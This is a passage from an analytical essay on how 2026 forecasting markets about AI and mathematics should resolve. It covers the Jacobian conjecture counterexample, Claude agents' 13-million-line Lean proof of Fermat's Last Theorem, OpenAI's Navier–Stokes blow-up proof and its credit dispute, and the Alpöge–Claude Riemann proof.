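One reasonable objection is that the strongest version may be the easiest to refute, as with Erdős Problem 654. The two-variable case is also arguably the original problem. Rodríguez Díaz (2025), in *On the origin of the Jacobian conjecture*, traced the statement from Ott-Heinrich Keller's 1939 paper back to an 1884 paper by Ludwig Kraus, who thought he had proved it. Kraus stated it for two variables, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*, and computations have since confirmed that case for polynomials up to degree 100.

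Still, the entry in van Doorn's list is just "Jacobian conjecture", which mathematicians normally use to mean the general claim. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, states the conjecture for any number of variables and says that Alpöge refuted it. The two-variable case is better seen as a separate problem that remains open.

**Had a human already solved it?** No earlier counterexample is known. Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner both published proofs that turned out to be wrong, but these don't count as earlier solutions because they were meant to show that the conjecture is true.

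The easiest condition to meet is that mathematicians accept the result. Gao constructed further counterexamples in every dimension above two. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) converts the map into a counterexample of a special form in 90 dimensions and uses it to refute a related conjecture. A post on X is enough for van Doorn, but Barnett's market would still need a journal article.

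**Did the AI do over 90% of the work?** The work was finding the map. People had no long argument to repair, and checking the answer took very little effort. Mathew's question shouldn't count against the AI, because van Doorn had already put the problem on his list. If Alpöge typed a short request and went to watch the final, as his post suggests, the AI did well over 90% of the work.

However, the only evidence for this is a joke by an employee of the company that sells the model. Alpöge is an expert, and Roytburg writes that Alpöge has spent a decade using algorithms on this kind of problem. A single suggestion from him, such as starting from products of polynomials, could have accounted for most of the thinking. He says he guided the early steps of the Riemann proof he announced in November, and he may have done the same in July.

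Van Doorn's rule about human-written texts less than three months old has the same problem. Nobody has pointed to such a text, but people outside Anthropic can't check what the model read.

A sentence or two of disclosure from Alpöge would help a lot. Gao discloses in his paper that the main idea and framework are his own and that Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing. The Leiden Declaration, published a month before Alpöge's post, calls on researchers to disclose their use of AI, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. For applying van Doorn's rule, however, it is more useful to disclose what the human did.

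If van Doorn accepts a credible claim until someone shows that a person helped substantially, the answer is YES. If he wants evidence for the 90%, he needs more than the post. The first approach fits his rules better, because they make an exception for collaborations and nobody has shown that this was one. A YES therefore seems more likely than not.

Van Doorn's actual ruling is unknown. The newest available copy of the market, on an aggregator site, dates from June 2026, before the counterexample, and no later statement by him has been found. In that copy, "Before 2027" stood at 21% on Manifold, down from 29% in April. The unit distance result in May had evidently not convinced the market's few traders that a conjecture on the list would be settled next.

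### Astra's ten results

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from its model Astra. A result matters for van Doorn's market only if it settles a conjecture on his list.

OpenAI's failed attempts at other problems were more informative for the Millennium questions. After the announcement, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that "We still haven't solved math" and that the company had tried other major problems without success so far. These apparently included Millennium problems, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

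Brown did not say how hard OpenAI had tried, so the July failure was evidence only about one model using one amount of computing. In September, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

### OpenAI and the Riemann hypothesis

The question of whether a disproof counts had already come up in Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*. The rules originally accepted a proof of the hypothesis or a proof that it is undecidable. When a trader asked whether a proof that it is false would also count, the creator said it would. The rules now include it, so traders did not have to argue about the meaning of "proof" after the event.

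Unlike van Doorn's, the market has no autonomy clause. A paper on arXiv with OpenAI researchers among its authors qualifies, and the rules don't require them to have used AI. For a proof by outside researchers using an unreleased OpenAI model to count, they must have privileged access and run the model on computers belonging to OpenAI or its partners. It is unclear whether a university mathematician's proof of the hypothesis using the public version of ChatGPT would count, because the rules give only examples of a "proof from OpenAI" and this isn't one of them.

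The market also resolves NO if anyone else publishes a valid proof before OpenAI does. A low price could therefore mean that traders doubted that OpenAI could produce a valid proof, or that they expected a competitor to publish one first.

On 19 April 2026, the price was 3%, with 38 traders. One of them put the chance below 10⁻⁵ for the year, and below 10⁻³ even within the five years that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had suggested in a clip. But he didn't think it was worth tying up his mana for that long. Even a trader who was certain of NO would earn only about 3% by the end of December, so prices this close to zero are weak evidence of whether the true chance is 1% or one in a million. The trader may well be right about the outcome, but 10⁻⁵ looks far too confident after the events of the following months.

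Progress on the Riemann hypothesis doesn't have to move a market like this one. The hypothesis says that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of primes, lie on a single line called the critical line. Mathematicians have proved weaker statements about the share of these zeros on the line. Norman Levinson showed in 1974 that it is more than a third, and Brian Conrey showed in 1989 that it is more than two fifths. Claude has since contributed a result about this share.

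Such a result can be good mathematics without resolving the question. Even a proof that the share is 100% would not be enough, because the hypothesis allows no exceptions, and a 100% share of infinitely many zeros can still leave some out. In the same sense, 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, although there are infinitely many squares. Anthropic makes Claude, so Claude could resolve this market only by proving or disproving the whole hypothesis before OpenAI does, which would make the answer NO.

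That became a real possibility in November, when Alpöge announced the proof he had found with Claude. If it is valid, OpenAI has lost the race. If it has a fatal error, OpenAI has until the end of December to publish its own proof, and the question's creator can extend the deadline while mathematicians check it.

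## 2023 to September 2026: questions on formalizing landmark theorems

Another group of Manifold markets is about when somebody will formalize a famous proof. Rediscovery and human help, two of the usual difficulties, don't matter here because the informal proofs are already known and the rules don't mention AI. The markets differ mainly in where the finished proof has to appear, and after September 2026 this difference determines how two of them should resolve.

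### What Buzzard promised

In their comments, the traders repeatedly mention Buzzard's project to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. He says in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* that he has been talking about the idea since 2017. In 2023, the EPSRC, a British public body that funds science, awarded him £1 million to work on it for five years from October 2024. In the abstract of a Cambridge talk, Buzzard (2024) calls this a grant "to begin formalising the proof", by which he meant only the start of the work.

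Wiles's argument rests on several large theorems from before 1990. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard explains that he promised the EPSRC to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem only as far as results known in the 1980s. Doing only that would have left the final theorem dependent on assumptions not proved in Lean. He also promised to add basic objects of number theory to Mathlib and to write a document that lets people explore the proof. He chose a modern proof, based on ideas of Khare, Taylor and others, over the one from the 1990s.

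The project was not needed to establish that the theorem is true. Buzzard says he was 99.9% sure of the existing proof, and that most number theorists are 100% sure.

### Downloadable, accepted or merged

Bolton Bailey, the trader who expected a brute-force search to settle Barnett's market, opened a Manifold market on the closely related modularity theorem. *Will we have a formalized proof of the Modularity theorem by 2029-05-01?* resolves YES if a "full formal proof" in Lean, Coq, Isabelle or a similar language is publicly available to download, whether or not anyone has merged, refereed or accepted it.

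The modularity theorem says that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and it is modular if the number of solutions modulo each prime follows a pattern given by a modular form, a highly symmetric function. Wiles and Taylor proved the theorem for semistable curves, which behave fairly well modulo every prime, and that was enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Taylor and three other mathematicians proved the general case a few years later.

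In a copy from July 2025, the market stood at 65%, with 28 traders. One trader thought Buzzard's grant covered all of Wiles's proof, so Buzzard would only have to finish five months early. Others pointed out that the grant covered only reducing the proof to results known in the 1980s, and that Wiles had not proved the full modularity theorem. Buzzard's project could therefore have met all its goals without settling this market. Traders who put the chance at 65% were presumably counting on AI or other volunteers, or had misread the grant.

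Bailey's second market lists theorems that somebody might formalize by the end of 2028. A theorem counts if a complete, verified proof is in Lean's main library or in a public repository "merged or accepted by the Lean community". No organization accepts repositories on the community's behalf, so Bailey would have to decide what acceptance means.

Fermat's Last Theorem stood at 34% in Manifold's *Which theorems will be formally proven in Lean* in May 2025, when the question had 10 traders, and at 78% on Manifold that October. By April 2026 it had fallen to 63%, and the question had been retitled *Which theorems will be officially formally proven in Lean*. The question had only 22 traders and less than 1,000 mana traded in total, so the drop may mean nothing. That April, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved more than 20 years earlier, was at 20%, and the Hodge conjecture,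 which was still open, was at 15%. Formalizing a known proof should be far more likely than finding a new one and then formalizing it, so traders had probably not thought hard about these entries.

The third market is Manifold's *Will Fermat's last theorem proof be completely formalized in Lean in 2026?*, opened by Grothenfla, who also opened the market on a "principal solver" for the Millennium problems. The Fermat market requires the formalization to be merged into Mathlib by 31 December 2026 and to cover "the entire theorem as originally proved by Wiles and Taylor", not only special cases.

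A trader called rayman2000 asked whether everyone could agree that a formalization was correct without Mathlib including it. Buzzard answered that this was "almost certainly what will happen, at least initially". He said that his own code is less polished than Mathlib's reviewers demand, and that after a project of this kind, the basic facts often end up in Mathlib while the main theorem doesn't. He gave Floris van Doorn's project on Carleson's theorem as an example. The trader then bought 20 mana of NO.

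Grothenfla agreed that the market didn't measure what he wanted to know, but in January 2026 he refused to change the rule, to avoid harming people who had already bet. He said he might create another market. Barnett had faced the same choice in 2023 and rewrote his journal clause within a day. Grothenfla's decision was fairer to his traders, but it made the price a very poor guide to the chances of formalization. The price on Manifold was 11% in March and 9% in May. Even someone certain that a complete formal proof would appear by the summer could still have sensibly bet on NO at those prices.

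All three are Manifold markets. A brief search turned up no Metaculus question about formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Eleven days in August

On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard had first heard about it in an email from a stranger, whom he assumed was a crank.

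Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia University, ran the project with dozens of Claude agents working in parallel. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform Peng's group had built.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that keeps a theorem's statement separate from its proof. An agent can post a difficult theorem, state a few simpler ones, and prove that the difficult theorem follows from them. Other agents can then prove the simpler theorems or break them down further. Once every statement at the bottom of the resulting tree has been proved, so has the original theorem. Nobody may edit a published statement, so an agent can rely on it while others are still looking for a proof. The separation also saves a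 lot of computing, because Lean doesn't have to recheck everything that depends on a theorem whenever its proof changes.

DAPLab, the Columbia lab behind Prove2Me, concludes that the environment agents work in matters as much as the model. The failed attempts partly support this, but nobody has published a controlled comparison, and the lab is describing its own product. The failed attempts also contributed about 7% of the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate.

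The people involved did very little mathematics. According to Anthropic's technical account of the Lean formalization, they wrote the one-line statement of the goal and otherwise only encouraged the agents or commented on priorities, as in Peng's instruction "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents did build on earlier human work, using Mathlib and adapting 106 files from Buzzard's project and another formalization.

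The agents' own forecasts were much too cautious. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that finishing a theorem by Barry Mazur would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, they needed 2 hours and 16 minutes for a step that one agent had expected to take weeks. Two of the hardest parts remained incomplete until the last minute of the run, so even someone watching the list of finished theorems could easily have misjudged how close the proof was to completion.

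### The route of the proof

Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Proving this for n = 4 and every odd prime n is enough, because every other exponent above 2 is a multiple of one of these. A solution for n = 15, for example, would also give one for n = 5, since a¹⁵ = (a³)⁵.

The agents followed a 1995 exposition of the original argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some large prime p. These numbers define an elliptic curve, the Frey curve, with the equation

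y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

The proof then shows in three steps that this curve can't exist:

1. Some points on the curve, if one allows complex coordinates, give zero when added to themselves p times. Mazur's work shows that these points don't split into smaller systems in a certain sense. Mathematicians call this irreducibility.
2. The curve is modular, so there is a modular form that matches it.
3. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then gives a second, simpler modular form that agrees with the first one modulo p. This second form would have to be of weight 2 and level 2, two numbers that classify modular forms, and no form of the required kind has these values. The original equation therefore has no solution.

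Wiles and Taylor contributed the second step. It starts with a theorem by Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell, which provides a modular form that matches the curve modulo 3. Wiles and Taylor showed that, under certain conditions, such a partial match implies a complete one. If the conditions fail at 3, the proof uses 5 instead.

Buzzard notes on Xena that the new argument works only for primes 17 and above. Best, Birkbeck, Brasca and Rodriguez had already covered the smaller odd primes by formalizing the theorem for a class of primes that includes every odd prime below 37.

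### Checking 13 million lines

A theorem marked "Proved" on Prove2Me needs a further check. The platform tests each proof separately and assumes the statements that the proof relies on, so someone has to confirm that the proofs fit together. The Anthropic team first recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, then built the whole tree as a single Lean project. The build fails if the final theorem uses "sorry" or any axiom beyond Lean's standard three.

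The team also ran two checking tools written by others. Comparator comes from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. It compares the proved statement with a reference file, checks the axioms and runs the entire proof through the kernel again. nanoda is an independent version of the kernel in another programming language, so an error in Lean's own kernel would go unnoticed only if nanoda had it too. Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran Comparator, and both worked.

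The final statement is unusually easy to trust because it mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. The agents wrote thousands of definitions and statements, some of which were wrong at first. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma before another found a counterexample. Such errors waste time, but they can't weaken the final theorem. If the agents had defined "modular" incorrectly and still derived Fermat's Last Theorem from it, the proof would still be valid. The project also derives Mathlib's own version of the statement, which people had written long before.

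Most theorems don't have this advantage. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found only about 43% of proved statements matched their intended meaning. On their platform, people are therefore asked to approve a project's main statements and definitions. For those who can't read Lean, an AI agent that hasn't seen the original translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the original.

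### What the experts made of it

Buzzard was pleased, but he didn't think mathematicians had learned anything new about Fermat's Last Theorem. He wrote on Xena that the formalization "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing". He was excited about its implications for autoformalization. If AI agents can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, they could soon check new papers as they appear and find arguments that rely on results "known to the experts" but never written down. He still has work to do, because the agents didn't formalize the modern proof or write the guide for human readers that he promised.

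Other reactions varied widely. The mathematician David H. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, wrote that the news shocked mathematicians, who had not expected such a proof in the foreseeable future. He exaggerated the surprise by claiming that Buzzard's project had begun only a few weeks earlier, when it was almost two years old. Computational Complexity (2026) wrote the same day that the formalization had "hardly caused a stir". Traders on Bolton Bailey's list had considered such a proof possible, although their deadline was more than two years away.

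Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million. The run used about six billion output tokens, which a commenter in the Hacker News discussion started by jlebar (2026) estimated would cost $300,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. The estimate leaves out the text the model read, which would add to the bill, and Anthropic presumably pays less than its customers. It is still useful as an order of magnitude.

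### The three markets after the announcement

No stored copy of these markets dates from after 4 September, so the creators' rulings are unknown, but the criteria allow fairly clear answers for all three.

**The question of whether the proof will be merged into Mathlib by the end of 2026 will almost certainly resolve NO.** Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic published with its account of the Lean proof, is that the code would fail most of Mathlib's mechanical entry rules. More than 900 files exceed the 1,500-line limit, and the code has no comments. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. After a move to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. Mathlib also requires contributors to understand everything an AI wrote for them, and nobody could claim to understand 13 million lines. More than 2,600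 proposed changes were already waiting in mid-2026.

The other condition in Grothenfla's rules, "as originally proved by Wiles and Taylor", probably means the full theorem. If it meant the original method, the Anthropic proof would still qualify because it follows the argument from the 1990s, but Buzzard's modern proof might not have qualified.

**The question about merging or acceptance by the end of 2028 resolves YES.** The code is in a public repository. Lean's developers list the announcement in the history of Lean on their website, and Buzzard, one of the best-known members of the community, has checked the proof and congratulated Anthropic. He also counts it as the last theorem on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 formalization challenges, a benchmark that had been running for 20 years. One possible objection is that the community has never formally accepted the repository. But the rule also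 mentions other public repositories, which would be redundant if acceptance required Mathlib's approval.

**The modularity theorem does not yet have a full formal proof, and the market's deadline is May 2029.** Fermat's Last Theorem requires much less than the full modularity theorem, as one of the market's traders had pointed out. The agents proved the deep theorems only in the cases the argument requires, and according to the documentation, none of them "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". The proof shows that the Frey curve is modular, which is far less than showing it for every elliptic curve with rational coefficients.

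This market still has more than two and a half years to run, and 65% now looks low. The agents built much of what the proof needs in 11 days, and the theorem has had a complete informal proof for decades. The main doubt is whether anyone will pay for the formalization, since the general theorem is less famous than Fermat's. Its statement also needs more care, because an incorrect definition of "modular" would change what a formal proof of the modularity theorem proves, though it couldn't affect Fermat's Last Theorem. Bailey would therefore need someone who can read the definitions.

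### A false proof with blue check marks

Lean's check marks are no substitute for this work. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a few lines of code that Lean 4.33.1 wrongly marked as a correct proof of the theorem.

The trick relies on Lean having two ways to evaluate an expression. It can work from the definitions, or it can compile the expression and run it as a program, which is faster. The two methods should always give the same result, but they gave different results for a function that extracts part of a string. When the starting position was extremely large, the definition gave an empty string, while the compiled program returned the whole string. Trail of Bits used the first result to prove that the extracted part was empty and the second to prove that it read "a truly marvelous proof". These two statements contradict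 each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

The company stresses that the kernel was not at fault. If a proof relies on the bug, the command that lists its axioms shows a fourth one, `native_decide`, which makes Lean accept the compiled program's result. The Anthropic proof uses only the three standard axioms, so it can't rely on this bug. The formal proof of the Morgan–Mullen conjecture does rely on the compiler, though nothing suggests that this bug affects it. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

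A forecasting question that allows only the standard axioms would reject such a proof, but not one that relies on a bug in the kernel itself. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a kernel bug from the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, but it gives no details, and the site isn't a strong source. The best protection is to check the proof with a second kernel such as nanoda, which a cautious question writer could require.

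### What it costs to make Lean the judge

A formal proof can be far longer than the argument it checks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages and a later formalization took 1.2 million lines. Most of the difference comes from one deep theorem that the paper could cite but the formalization had to prove from the beginning, because Lean's library didn't contain it. The Jacobian counterexample, which needs only polynomial arithmetic, had a Lean check by the next morning. How long a formal proof takes therefore depends heavily on how much of its background somebody has already formalized.

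In principle, people need to formalize this background only once. Buzzard says in Anthropic's announcement that AI formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon". Claude's assessment of the Fermat code is less encouraging, because much of it is duplicated, restricted to special cases or likely to break with the next version of Lean. The code's definitions could still serve as a model for cleaner versions in Mathlib.

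Smaller projects are already fairly cheap. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Goldbach's weak conjecture says the same about every odd number above 5. Harald Helfgott proved it in 2013, and it stood at 24% on Bailey's list in April 2026. The new formalization wouldn't settle that entry because it leaves out smaller odd numbers, but it covers closely related mathematics.

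Buzzard's Annals Challenge of August 2026 is a harder test. Minifeed's *Fermat's Last Theorem* describes it as a set of 50 Lean statements of important recent theorems from the *Annals*. Because the statements are fixed in advance, they are also a good basis for a forecasting question, since nobody has to argue afterwards about whether an AI proved the right theorem.

FrontierMath Erdős applies the same idea to its 68 open problems. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already stated 50 of them in Lean, and Epoch had an AI write the other 18. A model must prove or disprove the Lean statement, and Comparator checks the result. Epoch says that its staff are not Lean experts and that some statements may contain errors, so it is looking for experts to review them.

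Epoch runs the models itself and publishes the failures, and no mathematician has to read hundreds of plausible but wrong proofs. This addresses several of the problems that made earlier Erdős results hard to interpret.

Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which don't count towards its score. Over all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

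| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch spent more than $220,000 on all the attempts, or about $44,000 per solved problem, which is much more than each successful run cost by itself.

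The scores also combine two abilities, because a model has to find a proof and formalize it within the same budget. A model that has the right idea but runs out of money while writing the Lean code scores zero, the same as a model with no idea. This favours problems that need little background. If the estimate of $300,000 for Fermat is about right, each line of that proof cost a little over two cents. At that rate, the 1.2 million lines for the unit distance proof would cost roughly $28,000, more than 90 times Epoch's budget per problem. If that conjecture had still been open and on Bloom's list, a model that found the 18-page proof would probably have scored zero on it.

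## September to December 2026: the Navier–Stokes proof and the Millennium questions

Until September 2026, nobody had a serious case for resolving any of the Millennium questions YES. By the end of November, three results might have justified a YES. OpenAI had published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had claimed a stronger one, and Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's proof is the hardest to judge, because people disagree about who deserves the credit and whether it solves the right problem.

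### The problem and its four versions

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. For a fluid whose volume can't change, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f and ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (high for honey, low for water), and f is an outside force such as stirring. The first equation is Newton's second law applied to a fluid, and the second keeps the fluid's volume constant.

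The Millennium problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can develop a blow-up, or singularity, where the speed becomes infinite after a finite time. Viscosity tends to smooth a flow out, but nobody knew whether it always does so fast enough to prevent a blow-up. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the main quantity mathematicians can control is the fluid's total energy, and that this isn't enough in three dimensions. Halving a solution's size, doubling its speed and making it evolve four times as fast gives another solution with half the energy. A limit on the energy therefore doesn't prevent the fluid from forming ever smaller and faster whirls.

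The official statement, by the Princeton mathematician Charles Fefferman, has four versions, and proving any one of them solves the problem:

| | Fluid fills all of space | Flow repeats periodically in space |
|---|---|---|
| Every smooth flow stays smooth, with no outside force | A | B |
| Some flow breaks down, with a smooth outside force allowed | C | D |

A and C could both be true, because only C allows a force. A smooth force might cause a breakdown in a flow that would never break down by itself.

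### OpenAI's proof

On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof of C and D by an internal AI system. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and the fluid's speed becomes infinite in finite time while its total energy stays finite. Without the force, the fluid would stay at rest, so this example can't settle A or B.

C allows a force only if it stays smooth. Anyone can write down a velocity that becomes infinite and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it, but that force would normally become infinite too. In *What is Navier-Stokes, the 90-year-old maths problem OpenAI says it solved?*, Raj describes how the proof keeps the force smooth. As a vortex spirals inward and stretches, the terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity all become very large, but they cancel so precisely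 that the remaining force is smooth.

OpenAI had been training the model since late August. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, it set the model to work on all six open ones. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." The number of agents grew from about 100 to as many as 10,000, and they could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean.

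The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that 300 billion would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. OpenAI put the cost at "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. OpenAI did not announce a solution to any of the other five problems at the time.

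OpenAI suggested versions A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so nobody had to know in advance which answer was right. This matters for the autonomy clauses.

### The method behind it

The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had thought of using the force years earlier. Most experts leave it out of the equations because they assume that if a blow-up is possible with the force, it should also be possible without it. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) explains their strategy. One starts with a flow that solves the equations with some smooth force, then adds small ripples to the flow, which requires a small change in the force. If this change is much smaller than the ripples, one can repeat the step with finer and finer ripples, each set appearing closer to the moment of blow-up. In the limit, the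 velocity becomes infinite while the force stays smooth.

As Tao wrote on Mastodon, this works because the existing flow amplifies the ripples exponentially, while the ripples barely affect it. The ripples therefore become dominant just in time for the next step.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used the strategy for a simpler equation, which describes fluid in a porous material. Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Alpöge found a variant that also works for the Euler equations, the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, and they had a Lean proof too. A few hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that their variant was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes.

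OpenAI's proof follows a closely related strategy, according to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), and cites work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. The result is new, since nobody had published a blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force. But a large part of the idea came from human mathematicians, which matters a lot for Barnett's market.

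### Two accounts of the same week

Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* gives Buckmaster's account. He and Alpöge had worked on the problem for about a year and made a breakthrough on 15 August. They then spent weeks trying to understand the barely readable proof their AI models had written. Buckmaster says that after rumours of their work reached OpenAI, its team concentrated on the force, and that the team had not sent its first prompt before then.

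They had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When Buckmaster asked whether the model had access to these sessions, OpenAI told him it did not look up user data. He says he got no answer when he asked about training. He also says OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper on its result but wanted to leave out Alpöge, who works for a competitor. He says that when he threatened to tell the media, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" He and Alpöge released their unfinished papers just before midnight on 7 September. Buckmaster said he was making no accusation.

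OpenAI agrees that it started after hearing a rumour, but says it realized only later that the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. After finishing its own proof, it contacted them to offer a joint announcement that would recognize their priority. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two approaches appeared to differ. Sébastien Bubeck, the researcher whom Buckmaster accused of wanting to exclude Alpöge, called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

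OpenAI initially said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Hindustan Times, it later ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts, even through training, based on an internal investigation.

Both sides agree that the rumour came first. Hearing that somebody has solved a problem is useful because it shows that a solution is within reach, but the news itself contains no mathematics. They disagree about whether OpenAI also learned something about the method. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. Those could reveal a direct hint, but not what the model had learned in training, which outsiders have no way to check.

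### Checking and publication

The Lean proof is the main reason to believe OpenAI's result. But on 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the paper published with it. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the formal proof would show that the theorem is true, but people would still need to check the informal one.

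The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published on 11 September, states that the problem has "apparently been settled" and describes the Institute's process as "deliberately unhurried". The rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. If a journal published the proof in June 2027, the Institute could not consider it before June 2029. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize, so it has less reason than most authors to submit a paper. As of December 2026, no journal is known to have published OpenAI's proof.

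On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blow-up with no outside force. This would refute version A and prove C, which allows a force but doesn't require one. Their approach is to calculate numerically an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, finds the general strategy clear but thinks the paper needs more work before it is a properly written proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also not released a numerical data file needed to check a key step, so on 22 November nobody outside the team could check the proof in full.

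The Riemann proof appeared the same day and was in a much better state, at least formally. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean but no conventional paper. On 21 November, the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks, including one with the independent kernel nanoda, and found no errors.

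*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide to the proof written with three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove. On 22 November, the Clay Institute's website still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026). The Institute's president, Martin Bridson, has called the announcement historic but has not decided whether Alpöge can receive the prize. He said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era" (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

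### The race in question 4923

No stored copy of the forecasting questions on these problems dates from after 8 September, and no comment from their creators about the proof has been found. Any rulings are therefore unknown, and the proof's effect on the questions has to be inferred from the wording of their criteria.

isinlor's question 4923, whether AI will solve the next Millennium problem, has a good case for YES. OpenAI's proof came first, and OpenAI credits it to an AI. Even Buckmaster's complaint supports this in part, because he alleges that OpenAI finished the job with a single prompt. What is still pending is whether the problem counts as "solved", if the resolver follows the Clay Institute's conditions.

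The main dispute is over the use of a force. Scientific American reports that OpenAI solved the Clay problem as written, but not as many experts imagine it, and that some may call this a loophole. The objection is reasonable as a comment on the mathematics, but it is a weak reason to resolve the question NO, because the question's title refers to a "Millennium Prize Problem" and the Clay Institute defined that problem. The Institute did not object to the force in its announcement.

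If the resolver rejects OpenAI's proof anyway, the next candidates are the two results of 20 November, both of which relied heavily on AI. The only human competitor is Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote a long draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. He had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, but thezvi reports that Masullo says it is far from ready and has a number of problems.

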